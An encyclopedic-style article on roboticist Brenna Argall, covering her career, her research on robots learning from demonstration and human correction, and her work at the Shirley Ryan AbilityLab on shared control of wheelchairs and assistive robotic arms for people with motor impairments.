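# Brenna Argall: Career and Research in Robot Learning and Assistive Robotics

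## Education, career dates and the ideas behind the work

Brenna Argall is a roboticist who founded and directs the argallab at the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago. She is also a professor of computer science, mechanical engineering, and physical medicine and rehabilitation at Northwestern University, according to the McCormick School of Engineering's *Core Faculty* list.

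Until 2011 she worked mainly on ways for people to teach robots, by showing them a task and then correcting what they did. Since then her subject has been powered wheelchairs and robotic arms for people with motor impairments, and in particular how a person and a computer can drive such a machine together. Two institutional biographies, Northwestern University's *Brenna Argall* and Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Brenna Argall, PhD*, give the main dates:

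- 2002: BS in mathematics, Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh, with minors in music and biological sciences
- Before graduate school: a computational biology position in the Laboratory of Brain and Cognition at the US National Institutes of Health
- 2006: MS in robotics, Carnegie Mellon
- 2009: PhD in robotics, Carnegie Mellon
- 2009–2011: postdoctoral fellowship in robot learning at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), Switzerland
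- 2011 onwards: Northwestern University and the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago, the hospital's earlier name

### Policies and learning from demonstration

A robot that acts on its own needs a rule for choosing its next action, called a policy. Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, reviewed research on learning policies from examples. The survey's formal model has a set of world states, S, and a set of actions, A. If the robot takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The robot usually has no direct access to the state, so it relies on sensor readings, which make up an observation z from a set of possible observations Z. A policy is a function π: Z → A, which assigns an action to each observation.

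For a wheeled robot driving down a corridor, the state includes the actual position of every wall and passer-by. The observation might be a row of distances from a laser scanner, and the action might be a forward speed and a turning speed. The policy has to supply sensible speeds for any row of distances the scanner could return, including rows nobody anticipated.

That last requirement makes policies hard to write by hand. In the classical approach, an engineer models how the world responds to the robot and derives the policy from that model. On her early research page, *Brenna D. Argall*, Argall notes that this often becomes intractable outside laboratories and factories, because the difficulties grow with the complexity of the robot and its surroundings. She writes that her main goal is to develop learning techniques that require less from robotics experts, and that her secondary goal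 is to make those techniques usable by non-experts.

In learning from demonstration, a robot learns from recorded examples of someone doing a task instead of relying on a hand-built model. The teacher might drive the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the sensor readings and the teacher's command at each moment, so each demonstration is a sequence of observation-action pairs. An algorithm generalises from these pairs to a policy that also covers observations the teacher never encountered. Argall and colleagues found several ways to gather examples and to derive a policy from them. The ways to gather examples range from teleoperation to teachers performing the task with their own bodies for the robot to imitate. Some algorithms fit a function directly from observations to actions, others learn a model of how the world responds and derive the policy from that,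 and others assemble a plan.

Learning from demonstration is attractive because the teacher needs to know how to do the task, but not how to program. Someone who drives a wheelchair through a narrow doorway every day may be unable to state the speeds and angles involved, but can be recorded doing it ten times. In *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) likewise say the method is worth choosing for behaviour that somebody can show but engineers cannot easily script or state as a quantity to optimise.

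A policy learned from demonstrations depends on the examples, so the robot may learn a poor rule for any part of the task that the teacher demonstrates badly or not at all. In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* (2009), Argall added a teacher's corrections after the demonstrations to address this kind of problem.

### Control interfaces and the severity of an impairment

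Argall's later work involves assistive machines that a person already operates, such as a powered wheelchair or a robotic arm mounted on one. These machines do what the person's impairment makes hard, and the person commands them through a control interface, such as the familiar joystick. People who cannot use a joystick may have a head array, which is a headrest with switches or proximity sensors, or a sip-and-puff straw, which turns sucking and blowing into commands. A seating clinician normally chooses the interface to suit what the person can physically do.

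Interfaces differ in how much a person can express through them. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, distinguish proportional interfaces, where the user chooses a signal and its strength, from discrete ones, where the user can only turn a signal on or off. Interfaces also differ in dimension, the number of independent signals a person can send at once. A joystick that tilts forward-back and left-right has two dimensions, while a straw has one.

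Since 2011, Argall has organised her work around a problem that her 2015 keynote paper, *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, calls a paradox. A more severe motor impairment often makes it harder to operate the machines that might help. An impairment limits how many distinct signals a person can produce, how strongly, and for how long before tiring. Many people with paralysis from an injury high in the spinal cord, or with a degenerative condition such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cannot use a two-axis joystick. The interfaces they can use generally carry one signal at a time, occasionally two, which makes the machine harder to control.

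This is less of a problem on a wheelchair, which has only two things to control, speed and heading. A joystick controls both at once. A driver using a straw has to go forward, stop to turn, and go forward again, which is slow but workable for many. A robotic arm is harder to control because its hand can move in three directions (left-right, forward-back and up-down) and turn about three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). That makes six degrees of freedom, not counting the opening and closing of the gripper.

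A two-axis joystick can command two of the arm's six motions at a time, so the designer divides the motions into groups, called control modes, and the user switches between them. *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* describes a typical arrangement, with x and y in one mode, z and yaw in the next, roll and pitch in a third, and the gripper in a fourth. An interface that controls d motions at a time needs at least n/d modes, rounded up, to cover n motions, so the arm's six motions require at least three modes with the joystick and six with a straw.

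Suppose a person using the joystick wants a drink. They move the robot's hand to the cup in x-y mode, then switch to z-yaw to lower and turn it, to roll-pitch to line up the fingers, and to gripper mode to close them. They then return to z-yaw to lift the cup, x-y to carry it to the mouth, and roll-pitch to tip it. One sip takes six mode changes if every movement is right the first time. If they control the robot with a straw instead, each motion has its own mode, so the same sequence takes ten changes, and any diagonal movement has to be made as a series of separate movements. If the user can only step through the modes in a fixed order, a single change may take several steps.

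These counts are minimums. A real system may have more modes because, as Gopinath and Argall (2020) note in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, the same motion can belong to more than one mode.

People using a sip-and-puff straw can also send commands they did not intend. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) used a straw with four signals: hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff. Two moved the robot in either direction along the current motion, and the other two switched to the next or previous mode. A puff slightly too hard or too soft can therefore change the mode when the person meant to move the robot, or the reverse. Breath is hard to regulate, and fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make it harder. The researchers describe sip-and-puff as among the most difficult interfaces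 to use, and often the only one available to people with severe impairments.

*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites a measurement in which mode switching took up 17.4% of task time. It also cites an interview with an expert user of a commercial arm, who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. That is one person's upper estimate, not an average. The 17.4% figure probably understates the burden, because it counts only the time spent switching and not the effort of keeping track of the current mode while watching the object. Argall told Shirley Ryan AbilityLab that operating a robotic arm with a head array or a straw can take more time and effort than having a caregiver do the task.

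In one of two small argallab experiments that bear on whether the interface is really the problem, Nejati Javaremi and Argall had 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, use a robotic arm for household tasks such as scooping cereal and unscrewing a jar. Each person tried a three-axis joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch, except that one injured participant without arm control could not use the joystick and another, who wore a neck brace, could not use the head array. People switched modes more when they rated the task as more difficult, and the correlation was stronger among the uninjured (0.49) than the injured (0.26). The choice of interface strongly affected how often people issued commands, how often they switched modes and how smooth their input was. Injury made little difference to these measures, except for the rate of joystick commands, but it did affect how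 smoothly the arm moved.

In the other experiment, a pilot, Gopinath and colleagues had people play two computer games that tested how well they could follow a path and how quickly they could respond to a prompt. The researchers then restricted the joystick and the head array to the straw's command scheme. People performed worse with both, and the differences between the three interfaces largely disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the limited command scheme causes much of the difficulty, not just the awkwardness of breathing into a tube.

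Neither experiment directly shows that difficulty rises with severity. The arm study compared injured people with uninjured ones, not mild injuries with severe ones, and its injured participants were about 18 years older on average. The case for Argall's paradox rests more on two steps of reasoning, both of which look solid: severe impairment rules out the richer interfaces, and the poorer ones make the same machine harder to drive.

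### Shared control

Argall's laboratory has mostly kept the commercial interfaces that people already use, and changed the machine instead of trying to improve the interface. Adding sensors and a computer to a wheelchair or an assistive arm makes it a kind of robot, with software that can take over some of the control. In the review *Autonomy in Rehabilitation Robotics* (2018), Argall argues that the potential benefit of this autonomy grows as impairments become more severe.

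In shared control, or shared autonomy, the person and the software both determine the motion. Argall writes it as a blend of two signals. The software computes a command u from information about the surroundings, and the person sends a command q through the interface. A blending function β combines them into û = β(u, q), which the machine carries out. The part that computes u is a policy in the sense given above, so Argall's research in robot learning and in assistive robotics shares many methods.

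A person and a machine can share control through a weighted average, û = αq + (1 − α)u, where q is the person's command and u is the machine's. With α = 1 the person has full manual control, and with α = 0 the machine is fully autonomous. If the driver commands half a metre per second and the software, detecting a wall, commands zero, an α of 0.5 gives a quarter of a metre per second. Many smart wheelchairs instead divide the work by level, so that the person chooses the destination and route while the machine steers and avoids obstacles.

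In most of robotics, the best division of control between human and robot is the one that makes the team perform best. Argall's 2013 workshop paper, *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, argues that assistive machines should instead be judged by whether users accept how control is shared. These devices support or attach to people's bodies, and their users overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible. By this standard, a wheelchair that drives flawlessly still fails if its occupant feels they have no control. Argall told Shirley Ryan AbilityLab that when software intervenes at the wrong moment, it takes away the agency it was supposed to restore.

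To step in at the right moment, the software has to infer what the person is trying to do, often from the person's commands alone. Gopinath and Argall point out that this inference is hardest with the limited interfaces. The people who use those interfaces also stand to gain most from the software's help. A joystick user can sweep a robotic arm towards a cup, but a straw user moves it a little way left, stops, and then moves it a little way forward, so for some time it could as well be heading for the plate.

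## Doctoral and postdoctoral research on teaching robots

Argall did her doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon with the roboticists Manuela Veloso and Brett Browning. Much of it concerned the Segway RMP, a mobile robot that balances on two wheels and steers by turning them at different speeds. In her thesis, Argall writes that earlier efforts to develop motion for this robot by traditional means had been tedious and required a lot of expertise.

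Demonstration removes some of that work, but the teacher still has to correct the learned policy when it goes wrong. Giving a mobile robot another demonstration requires returning it to the state in which it failed, which Argall describes as expensive and often impossible. She instead had the teacher comment on the run the robot had just made.

### Flagging the bad parts of a run

*Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007) describes the earliest version, in which the teacher pointed out only what was bad. The robot used a very simple policy called 1-nearest neighbour. It stored every observation-action pair from the demonstrations, and at each moment it found the stored observation nearest to the current one and copied its paired action.

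After a run, the teacher flags the stretches that went badly. Each stored example has a scaling factor. If the robot used an example in a flagged stretch, the algorithm raises that example's factor by κ/d, where d is the distance between the example and the observation at which the robot used it, and the constant κ sets how strongly criticism counts. A larger factor makes an example look further away, so the robot is less likely to copy it again.

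Suppose each stored example has a factor that starts at 1 and multiplies its distance from what the robot now observes. Two examples lie at distances 1.0 and 1.2, and κ is 0.5. The robot copies the first example, and the teacher flags the result. The first example's factor rises by 0.5/1.0 to 1.5, so its scaled distance becomes 1.5. The second example's scaled distance is still 1.2, so the robot copies that one next time.

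Under this assumption, dividing by d means that one flag always increases an example's scaled distance at the flagged observation by exactly κ. If the example has factor m, its new scaled distance there is (m + κ/d) × d = md + κ. At other observations, the increase depends on how close the example is. For an observation only 0.2 away, the first example's scaled distance rises from 0.2 to just 0.3, so the robot will probably keep using it there.

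The teacher doesn't need to know this arithmetic. Argall and her co-authors argue that people are generally better at judging a performance than at judging how an algorithm should change, which seems right, since anyone can see that a robot has swerved. But a flag carries little information. If the second example also turns out badly and the teacher flags it, its scaled distance rises from 1.2 to 1.7, and the robot returns to the first example, whose scaled distance is 1.5. When neither stored action is good, criticism alone cannot provide a better one.

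The team tested the method on a simulated robot that had to intercept a ball. A hand-written program gave the demonstrations, and a person's critique improved both the robot's success and its efficiency. A later paper, *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009), reports that the robot came to outperform the program on both measures. Since the robot could only copy the program's actions, it must have improved by choosing better among them. That is a real gain, but the test doesn't show how well the method handles the less tidy demonstrations a person would give.

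### Advice-operators

A correction gives the robot more information than a flag because it includes what the robot should have done. If the robot has only a few possible actions, such as "turn left" or "stop", the teacher can pick the right one. A Segway's actions are speeds, which can take any value and change many times a second. Nobody can watch a run and name the correct forward and turning speeds for each fraction of a second.

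Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) avoided this problem in *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* by translating broad advice into exact numbers. An advice-operator is a named correction that a computer applies to recorded actions. *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010) gives "Increase speed" as an example.

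If a robot records 30 observation-action pairs a second and spends three seconds taking a bend too slowly, the teacher can mark that stretch and choose an operator that raises speed by a tenth. The computer then changes the action in each of the 90 pairs, so that 0.50 metres per second becomes 0.55 and 0.60 becomes 0.66, and leaves the observations unchanged. It adds the corrected pairs to the dataset and derives the policy again. One piece of advice therefore produces 90 training examples, all from places the robot went.

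An expert still has to write the operators before teaching begins. A teacher can choose "increase speed" without knowing any robotics, but whoever defines that operator has to know what the robot's actions are and how large a change makes sense.

On the real Segway, advice improved both success and accuracy in reaching a given position, with results similar or superior to those from additional demonstrations. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) later found, in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control on a Mobile Robot*, that feedback improved policies more than extra demonstrations did, and with smaller datasets. The two methods also produced data in different areas of the state and action spaces, as one would expect, because a demonstration follows the teacher's route while a correction applies to the route the robot took, including its mistakes.

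In her thesis, Argall also used feedback to build complex behaviours from simple ones. *Teacher feedback to scaffold and refine demonstrated motion primitives on a mobile robot* (Argall, Veloso and Browning, 2011) describes the procedure, called Feedback for Policy Scaffolding. The teacher first demonstrates several simple motions, called primitives, and corrects the robot's attempt at each. The robot then tries a larger task that needs all of them, and the teacher corrects that attempt too.

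A robot that has separately learned to drive straight, turn left and turn right could use a teacher's corrections to learn a winding course that nobody had demonstrated in full. The corrections matter most when the robot switches motions, because it may start the next one at a speed or angle that the demonstrations of that motion did not include. In simulation, the robot learned a task that the teacher had not demonstrated, and feedback improved its success, speed and efficiency. The robot can also reuse these basic motions, called primitives, in other tasks without the teacher demonstrating them again.

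### The 2009 survey

Two months after the thesis, Argall, Veloso and Browning published their survey of learning from demonstration with Sonia Chernova, another roboticist who worked with Veloso. Research groups had been using different methods and different names for them, and the four proposed a structure for comparing the work. They sorted it first by how the robot obtains its examples and then by how it turns them into a policy.

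When a teacher teleoperates a robot, the robot records the demonstration through its own sensors as its own motors move, so the data already fit its body. If the teacher performs the task personally, the system has to translate human movements for a machine with different joints, reach and sensors, a difficulty roboticists call the correspondence problem.

Both of Argall's Carnegie Mellon methods derive a policy by fitting a function directly to the examples. Other algorithms learn a model of the world and search it for actions that earn a high reward, a number that scores how well the robot is doing. These algorithms can find behaviour the teacher never showed, but they need a suitable reward. Learning a plan works better for tasks with distinct steps, such as laying a table, than for steering.

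Argall's papers from this period repeatedly discuss the same weaknesses in demonstrations. In *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, Argall, Sauser and Billard (2010) name sparse data, poor correspondence, and ambiguous or low-quality examples from teachers. Sparse data are unavoidable on any complicated robot. An arm with seven joints, each limited to ten positions, has ten million possible postures, even without counting the positions of objects around it. Ambiguous examples can be worse than missing ones. If a teacher passes a chair on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the next, a policy that averages the two demonstrations will steer the robot into the chair.

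### Correcting a humanoid by touch

At EPFL, Argall moved from a two-wheeled robot to the iCub, a small humanoid with 53 degrees of freedom, seven of them in a single arm. She worked with Aude Billard and Eric Sauser in the Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory. To demonstrate a reach, the teacher wore motion sensors and moved their own arm, and the robot's arm followed. Precise demonstrations were hard because the teacher had to allow for how a differently built body would respond, sometimes while facing the robot as in a mirror.

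*Tactile Guidance for Policy Refinement and Reuse*, by Argall, Sauser and Billard, describes Tactile Policy Correction, a method in which a teacher corrects a robot by touching it. Four touchpads encircled the robot's forearm near the wrist, and a fifth sat on the back of its hand. Sliding fingers along opposite pads moved or rotated the arm, depending on whether the fingers went in the same direction.

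The policy first predicts a target pose, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and a separate controller then works out how to move the joints to reach it. When the teacher touches the robot, the software shifts the pose immediately and adds the same shift to every later prediction in that run, so the teacher does not have to keep pushing. The software records the whole corrected run as a new demonstration and derives the policy again, either to improve the original behaviour or to create a separate policy for a different task.

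A corrected run may contain far fewer points than the original demonstrations, so the algorithm weights the two groups. With N demonstrated points and Nc corrected ones, the weights are:

- demonstrated point: (1 − N/(N + Nc)) × (1 − w̄)
- corrected point: (1 − Nc/(N + Nc)) × w̄

With 900 demonstrated points and 100 corrected ones, each demonstrated point gets a weight of 0.1 × (1 − w̄) and each corrected point gets 0.9 × w̄. If w̄ is 0.5, these weights are 0.05 and 0.45. A corrected point counts nine times as much, but there are nine times as many demonstrated points, so each group totals 45. The factors 0.1 and 0.9 only cancel the difference in numbers, and w̄ sets the balance between demonstrated and corrected points.

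Before any corrected runs, w̄ is 0 throughout the movement. After each corrected run, w̄ at each point in the movement becomes the fraction of corrected runs in which the teacher had already touched the robot by that point. With one corrected run, w̄ is 0 before the first touch and 1 after it, so the demonstrations keep all their weight up to the touch and lose all of it from there on, even though they contain 900 points and the corrected run contains 100. If the teacher first touches the robot later in a second run, w̄ falls to 0.5 between the two touches.

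The longer study, *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, replaced this drastic rule with one that weights a corrected point according to how much the original demonstrations varied at that moment. Old and new points count equally where the demonstrations varied most, but the correction gets nearly all the weight where they agreed closely, which presumably means the task needs precision. For a new task, the study moved the existing demonstration points by the amount of the correction instead of adding the corrected run to the data.

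In the first experiment, the robot learned from five demonstrations to position its hand around a ball, and a fixed program closed the fingers. From 15 random starting positions, it lifted the ball 13 times before correction, all 15 times after one corrected run, and 14 times after three. These differences are small. The quality of the grip is better evidence of improvement, because an average of 1.7 fingers out of a possible three touched the ball before correction and 2.9 after the first corrected run.

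The effect was much larger when teaching new tasks. The original policy never succeeded with the ball in a different place, or with a bottle instead of the ball. After three corrected runs for each task, the robot succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with the moved ball and all attempts with the bottle. The teacher had to reposition the arm at only two distinct moments in the movement for the ball and three for the bottle.

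The longer study compared touch with simply giving more demonstrations. The robot began with four demonstrations of each grasp and then received either tactile corrections or four more demonstrations. Argall and colleagues tested each policy at 21 hand positions and found these success rates:

| Grasp | Four demonstrations | With touch | With four more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 71.4% | 95.2% | 66.7% |
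| Cylinder | 85.7% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Tray, right hand | 76.2% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| Tray, left hand | 90.5% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| Average | 81.0% | 92.9% | 75.0% |

On average, more demonstrations through the motion sensors made the robot perform worse, probably because people could not place its hand precisely with the sensors, so each new demonstration added variation that the policy reproduced. The spread of hand positions and orientations grew with more of these demonstrations and shrank with teaching by touch.

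The experimenters chose most of the 21 test positions at the edges of each policy's own range, so a policy with a narrower range was tested closer to its average position, where every policy in the table succeeded. This fairly measures what the robot would really do, but it means that part of the gain from touch came from making the robot less variable. The comparison is also weak evidence about demonstration in general. Argall and her co-authors acknowledge that the results are strongly tied to their robot and teleoperation system, and a better way to demonstrate might have closed the gap.

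The order of the tasks also mattered. In one sequence, the robot adapted its ball grasp to a cylinder and its cylinder grasp to a tray. Each adaptation raised the success rate from zero to more than 85% before any further refinement. In another, the robot started with the tray and adapted that grasp to the ball, and only 57.1% of the ball grasps succeeded until the teacher refined them. A tray can be grasped anywhere along its edge, and the robot carried that loose hand positioning over to the ball. However, a different person taught the second sequence, so teaching style may explain some of the difference.

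Argall, Sauser and Billard point out in their workshop paper *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion* that their algorithm distinguished only old data from new, not one teacher from another, although one person may demonstrate well and another badly. They leave open how a robot should judge the quality of its sources.

Argall's secondary goal had been to show that non-experts can teach a robot this way, but both teachers in the longer study already had robotics experience, so the results do not show that they can. She later studied a harder version of this question at Northwestern, with teachers who have motor impairments.

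The EPFL group also extended the method to the robot's fingers. In the first experiments, the iCub had no touch sensors in its hand, so it could not detect whether its grip was secure. In *Iterative Learning of Grasp Adaptation through Human Corrections*, Sauser, Argall and colleagues had a teacher press on the robot's fingertips to correct its hand posture. The robot learned from these corrections to adjust its grip based on the contact it sensed, so it could hold on to an object that someone pushed or pulled.

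### Learning from demonstration since then

Learning from demonstration grew steadily over the following decade. By 2020, Chernova and Billard saw the need for a new survey, which they wrote with Harish Ravichandar and Athanasios Polydoros. They again sort the field by how people give demonstrations and what the robot learns from them, as the 2009 survey did. This suggests that the earlier structure had lasted, although the agreement is less surprising because Chernova worked on both surveys.

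Kinesthetic teaching, in which a person physically moves the robot through a task, had become its own category alongside teleoperation and passive observation of a person. Teleoperation had expanded to include virtual reality and remote volunteers, who could supply large numbers of demonstrations. Many robots also learned a cost or reward from the examples, meaning that they inferred the teacher's goal and then found their own way to achieve it.

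Ravichandar and his co-authors also distinguish policies by whether their input is time, the state of the world, or raw observations such as camera images. Tactile Policy Correction used time, which works if the object stays where it was during training. If somebody moves it halfway through a reach, the robot keeps moving towards the old position. Argall, Sauser and Billard had already called this dependence on time a drawback.

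More recent robots learn from a much wider range of sources. *OmniTacTune* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that work from camera images and learn from human videos, teleoperation and robot demonstrations. Human videos greatly ease the shortage of examples because nobody has to operate a robot to make them, but they bring back the correspondence problem in full.

They also leave out touch. Yu and his co-authors find that such policies often fail in tasks that require fine contact, where success depends on local forces and the exact shape of the touching surfaces. Tactile data could supply this information, but they are still hard to collect and transfer poorly between sensors, robots and tasks. The researchers keep the visual policy and use reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by reward, to learn a tactile adjustment to it on the real robot. In Argall's experiments,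 a person made the adjustment by hand.

Researchers are still looking for easier ways for people to correct robots. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) observe that demonstrations can be hard to collect and that simple good-or-bad feedback carries little information. Much the same difficulty led Argall from critique to advice-operators. They use relative feedback, such as "more to the left", to guide reinforcement learning. Like an advice-operator, this feedback gives the direction of a correction without requiring the teacher to specify numbers.

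Some of the early limits are probably permanent. Ravichandar and his co-authors note that a robot learning from demonstrations is limited by its teacher's abilities unless it also explores for itself. They add that results still depend heavily on the teacher and on the combination of robot and interface, as they did when four extra demonstrations made the iCub worse at picking up a ball.

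## Northwestern posts, the hospital laboratory and honours

Argall joined Northwestern in 2011 as the June and Donald Brewer Junior Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, a title that Shirley Ryan AbilityLab lists among her honours. In 2016 she was an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science and of physical medicine and rehabilitation, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Brenna Argall Receives CAREER Award* (2016). Northwestern Engineering's *Two Faculty Inducted into the AIMBE College of Fellows* (2023) lists her as an associate professor in those fields and in mechanical engineering. Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Computer Science Recognizes Faculty Promotions* reports her promotion to full professor in all three fields from 1 September 2024.

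Northwestern University's expert directory and the Feinberg School of Medicine's *Brenna Dee Argall* list Argall as a full professor. Two outdated biographies, one from the hospital and one from the university's robotics centre, still list her as an associate professor. She advises students in Northwestern's master's programme in robotics and has taught a course on machine learning and artificial intelligence for robots.

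### A university laboratory inside a hospital

Argall is a professor at Northwestern and a research scientist at the hospital. Her doctoral students are enrolled at Northwestern but do their research in the hospital. One of them, Loke, describes herself as a Northwestern PhD student in mechanical engineering who works at the argallab under Argall's supervision.

Either institution can hold a grant. Grantome, a research funding database, lists Northwestern as the holder of one award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH RePORTER's *Human and Machine Learning for Customized Control of Assistive Robots* lists the hospital as the recipient of a later one.

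The Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago became the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab on 25 March 2017, when it opened a new $550 million building. Washburn (2017), in *Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, First-Ever “Translational” Research Hospital, Opens Doors*, explains that clinicians and scientists would share space in the building so that researchers would see firsthand what patients need. She opens by saying that 86% of scientific discoveries never leave the laboratory, but gives no source. Her article is also a press release for the new building, which makes it poor evidence that the arrangement works.

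The argallab was already in the hospital before the move. In her 2015 keynote paper, Argall describes its two main machines. One was a commercial powered wheelchair base, the Quantum 600, which a contractor had modified so that a computer could drive it. Her group added a small computer, ten infrared and four ultrasonic distance sensors, and a Kinect, Microsoft's depth camera. The other was Kinova's MICO, a robotic arm with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. The MICO is the research version of the JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm that hundreds of people were already using.

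The group wrote software to help people drive wheelchairs through doorways and park them at tables. Doorways are often difficult because they leave little room on either side. To find one, the software searches the depth image for a wall, then for a gap as wide as the Americans with Disabilities Act specifies for a door. To find a place to park at a table, it looks for a flat surface at a suitable height with clear space underneath. One version also looks for plates and bowls, because a place setting usually shows where a person would sit.

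Argall argues for keeping the interfaces that wheelchair users already have because clinicians can already supply them, users know how to operate them, and they don't distract users from the task. She made an exception for the body-machine interface, invented in the laboratory of Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, a senior research scientist at the same hospital. It turns whatever upper-body movement a paralysed person still has into control signals.

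Patients take part in the research mainly as experimental subjects, often alongside uninjured people, as in the robotic arm study by Nejati Javaremi and Argall. Therapists have also advised on designs and, in one case, found a commercial partner for the lab.

### Argall's case for clinically grounded research

Argall told Shirley Ryan AbilityLab that roboticists are always claiming their discoveries could be used in assistive technology. She did not think they made these claims in bad faith, but said many were not grounded in clinical practicalities. She said many groups treat a wheelchair as just another robot platform, whereas her lab always runs its wheelchair studies with people who have impairments. She knew of only one other autonomous robotics researcher in the world with a laboratory in a hospital.

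An engineer working without patients nearby could miss important limits on how patients control a wheelchair. A program that guesses the driver's destination from the combination of forward and turning speed may work well for a student with a joystick, who commands both at once, but someone driving with a straw cannot send that combination. Argall's group designed its own prediction methods with this restriction in mind.

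Argall says that putting patients first leads her to make very different decisions about what to study. One likely example is her interest in reducing the machine's help over time. Her keynote paper notes that the gold standard in rehabilitation is for a person to recover lost movement whenever possible. A roboticist who only wanted the arm to perform well would have little reason to return the difficult parts of a task to the user.

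Her account, which she gave to the hospital where she works, is mostly about her own choices. It doesn't show that research done in hospitals reaches patients more often than research done elsewhere. Her lab has also tested ideas far from the clinic. She and Todd Murphey, a Northwestern colleague, developed a computed measure of how far a machine should trust its user, and in their preliminary test three people performed a virtual balancing task. That seems a reasonable way to begin, but she says this kind of result needs grounding before anyone claims an assistive use.

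### The collaboration with LUCI

LUCI sells a sensor-based safety system for powered wheelchairs, similar to driver assistance in a modern car. Argall met the company through Jessica Presperin Pedersen, a research occupational therapist in the hospital's Wheelchair Seating Center, who had come across the LUCI team at a conference. Argall said the team liked that her lab always kept "the human in the wheelchair".

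The partnership led to a larger project, described in Northwestern Engineering's *Accelerating the Accessibility and Utility of Power Wheelchairs* (2022). The National Science Foundation (NSF) chose Argall's team as one of 16 in a programme on opportunities for people with disabilities, and gave it $724,415 for nine months. The work had three parts:

- Argall's lab would add navigation software and its own shared-control methods to a wheelchair fitted with LUCI's system. Sunrise Medical donated the chair, and the team leased the navigation software from Relay Robotics.
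- John Rogers, a Northwestern materials scientist and biomedical engineer, would develop a sensor that conforms to the user's body, so that almost any remaining movement could control the chair.
- LUCI, under its co-founder and chief technology officer Jared Dean, would develop an open standard for two-way communication between the chair and its control interface.

The third part deals with a limitation that joystick users may never notice. Argall explained that the joystick on existing powered wheelchairs sends information to the chair but receives none back. A two-way interface could, for example, alert the driver that the chair has slowed because of an obstacle.

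Members of Team Gleason, a charity for people with ALS, agreed to test Rogers's interface and an app from the argallab. Loke and Andrew Thompson, both doctoral students in mechanical engineering, worked on the project with the research assistant Joel Goh. Thompson had come to the lab through Northwestern's master's programme in robotics. *Andrew Thompson's portfolio* mentions a particular interest in low-cost assistive technology.

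After 11 years, Argall called this the first "really concrete opportunity" to see her lab's work used outside the lab, although she had worked with companies before. CPS-VO's *Learning control sharing strategies for assistive cyber-physical systems* describes an NSF project, begun in 2015, with plans to work with Kinova towards large-scale use of its results. In 2016 she also won an NIH small-business award with Innovative Design Labs to develop semi-autonomous functions for wheelchairs. Apparently neither had led to a comparable opportunity.

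The nine-month project was meant to end with a prototype and a bid for another 24 months of funding. Northwestern's notice of Argall's promotion in 2024 mentions neither further funding nor a product, but it is short, so this is weak evidence that nothing followed. Still, there is no good evidence that wheelchair users can buy anything that came out of the collaboration.

### The CAREER award and other grants

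In 2016, Argall received a CAREER award, the NSF's most prestigious grant for junior faculty, worth $525,000 over five years. The hospital and the engineering school both give that figure, while Northwestern University's *Promising young scientists receive prestigious CAREER award* (2016), a joint announcement with another winner, gives a round $500,000.

Her proposal, *Robot Learning from Motor-Impaired Teachers and Task Partners*, combined her work in robot learning and assistive robotics. A robot that simply copied a demonstration given through a straw would learn the pauses and accidental mode changes along with the task.

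Argall proposed algorithms designed to learn from people with motor impairments, who would then evaluate the algorithms. She told Washburn, in *Scientist Receives Prestigious National Science Foundation Award*, that the project would treat motor impairments "as an advantage rather than a constraint" for machine learning, and that users would be able to customise the machine's control. One plausible reading is that a person's limitations are useful data. If software can account for which signals someone finds hard to produce, it can better estimate what they meant by the signals they did send.

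Argall had several overlapping grants, so it is hard to say exactly what the award produced. Nejati Javaremi and Argall's arm study and the work on accidental straw commands both appeared in 2020, during the award's term, and relate to its subject. The clearest continuation is a later NSF project, described in *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* (Argall, 2023). Argall argues that a robot system limits what the human-robot team can achieve if it ignores how a person physically produces a command. The project applies this idea to shared control of a wheelchair and to teaching a robotic arm through demonstrations given by joystick, by worn motion sensors or by moving the arm directly.

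The US Office of Naval Research also funded Argall from 2016 to 2020 to study how a human-robot team should divide control when little information can pass between human and robot. According to the project title listed by Northwestern University, the division would depend on measures of trust in the human. Naval and assistive robotics face a similar problem, since an operator with a poor radio link and a wheelchair user who steers with a straw can both send the machine very little information.

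Two larger NIH grants supported the work on robotic arms. The first, from 2014 to 2017, funded research on shared control that users could customise. According to Grantome, how much the software intervened would depend on its confidence in its prediction and in the user's ability to do the task. The researchers planned to test it with uninjured people and people with injuries high in the spinal cord. Siddhartha Srinivasa, a roboticist then at Carnegie Mellon, collaborated with Argall on this subject.

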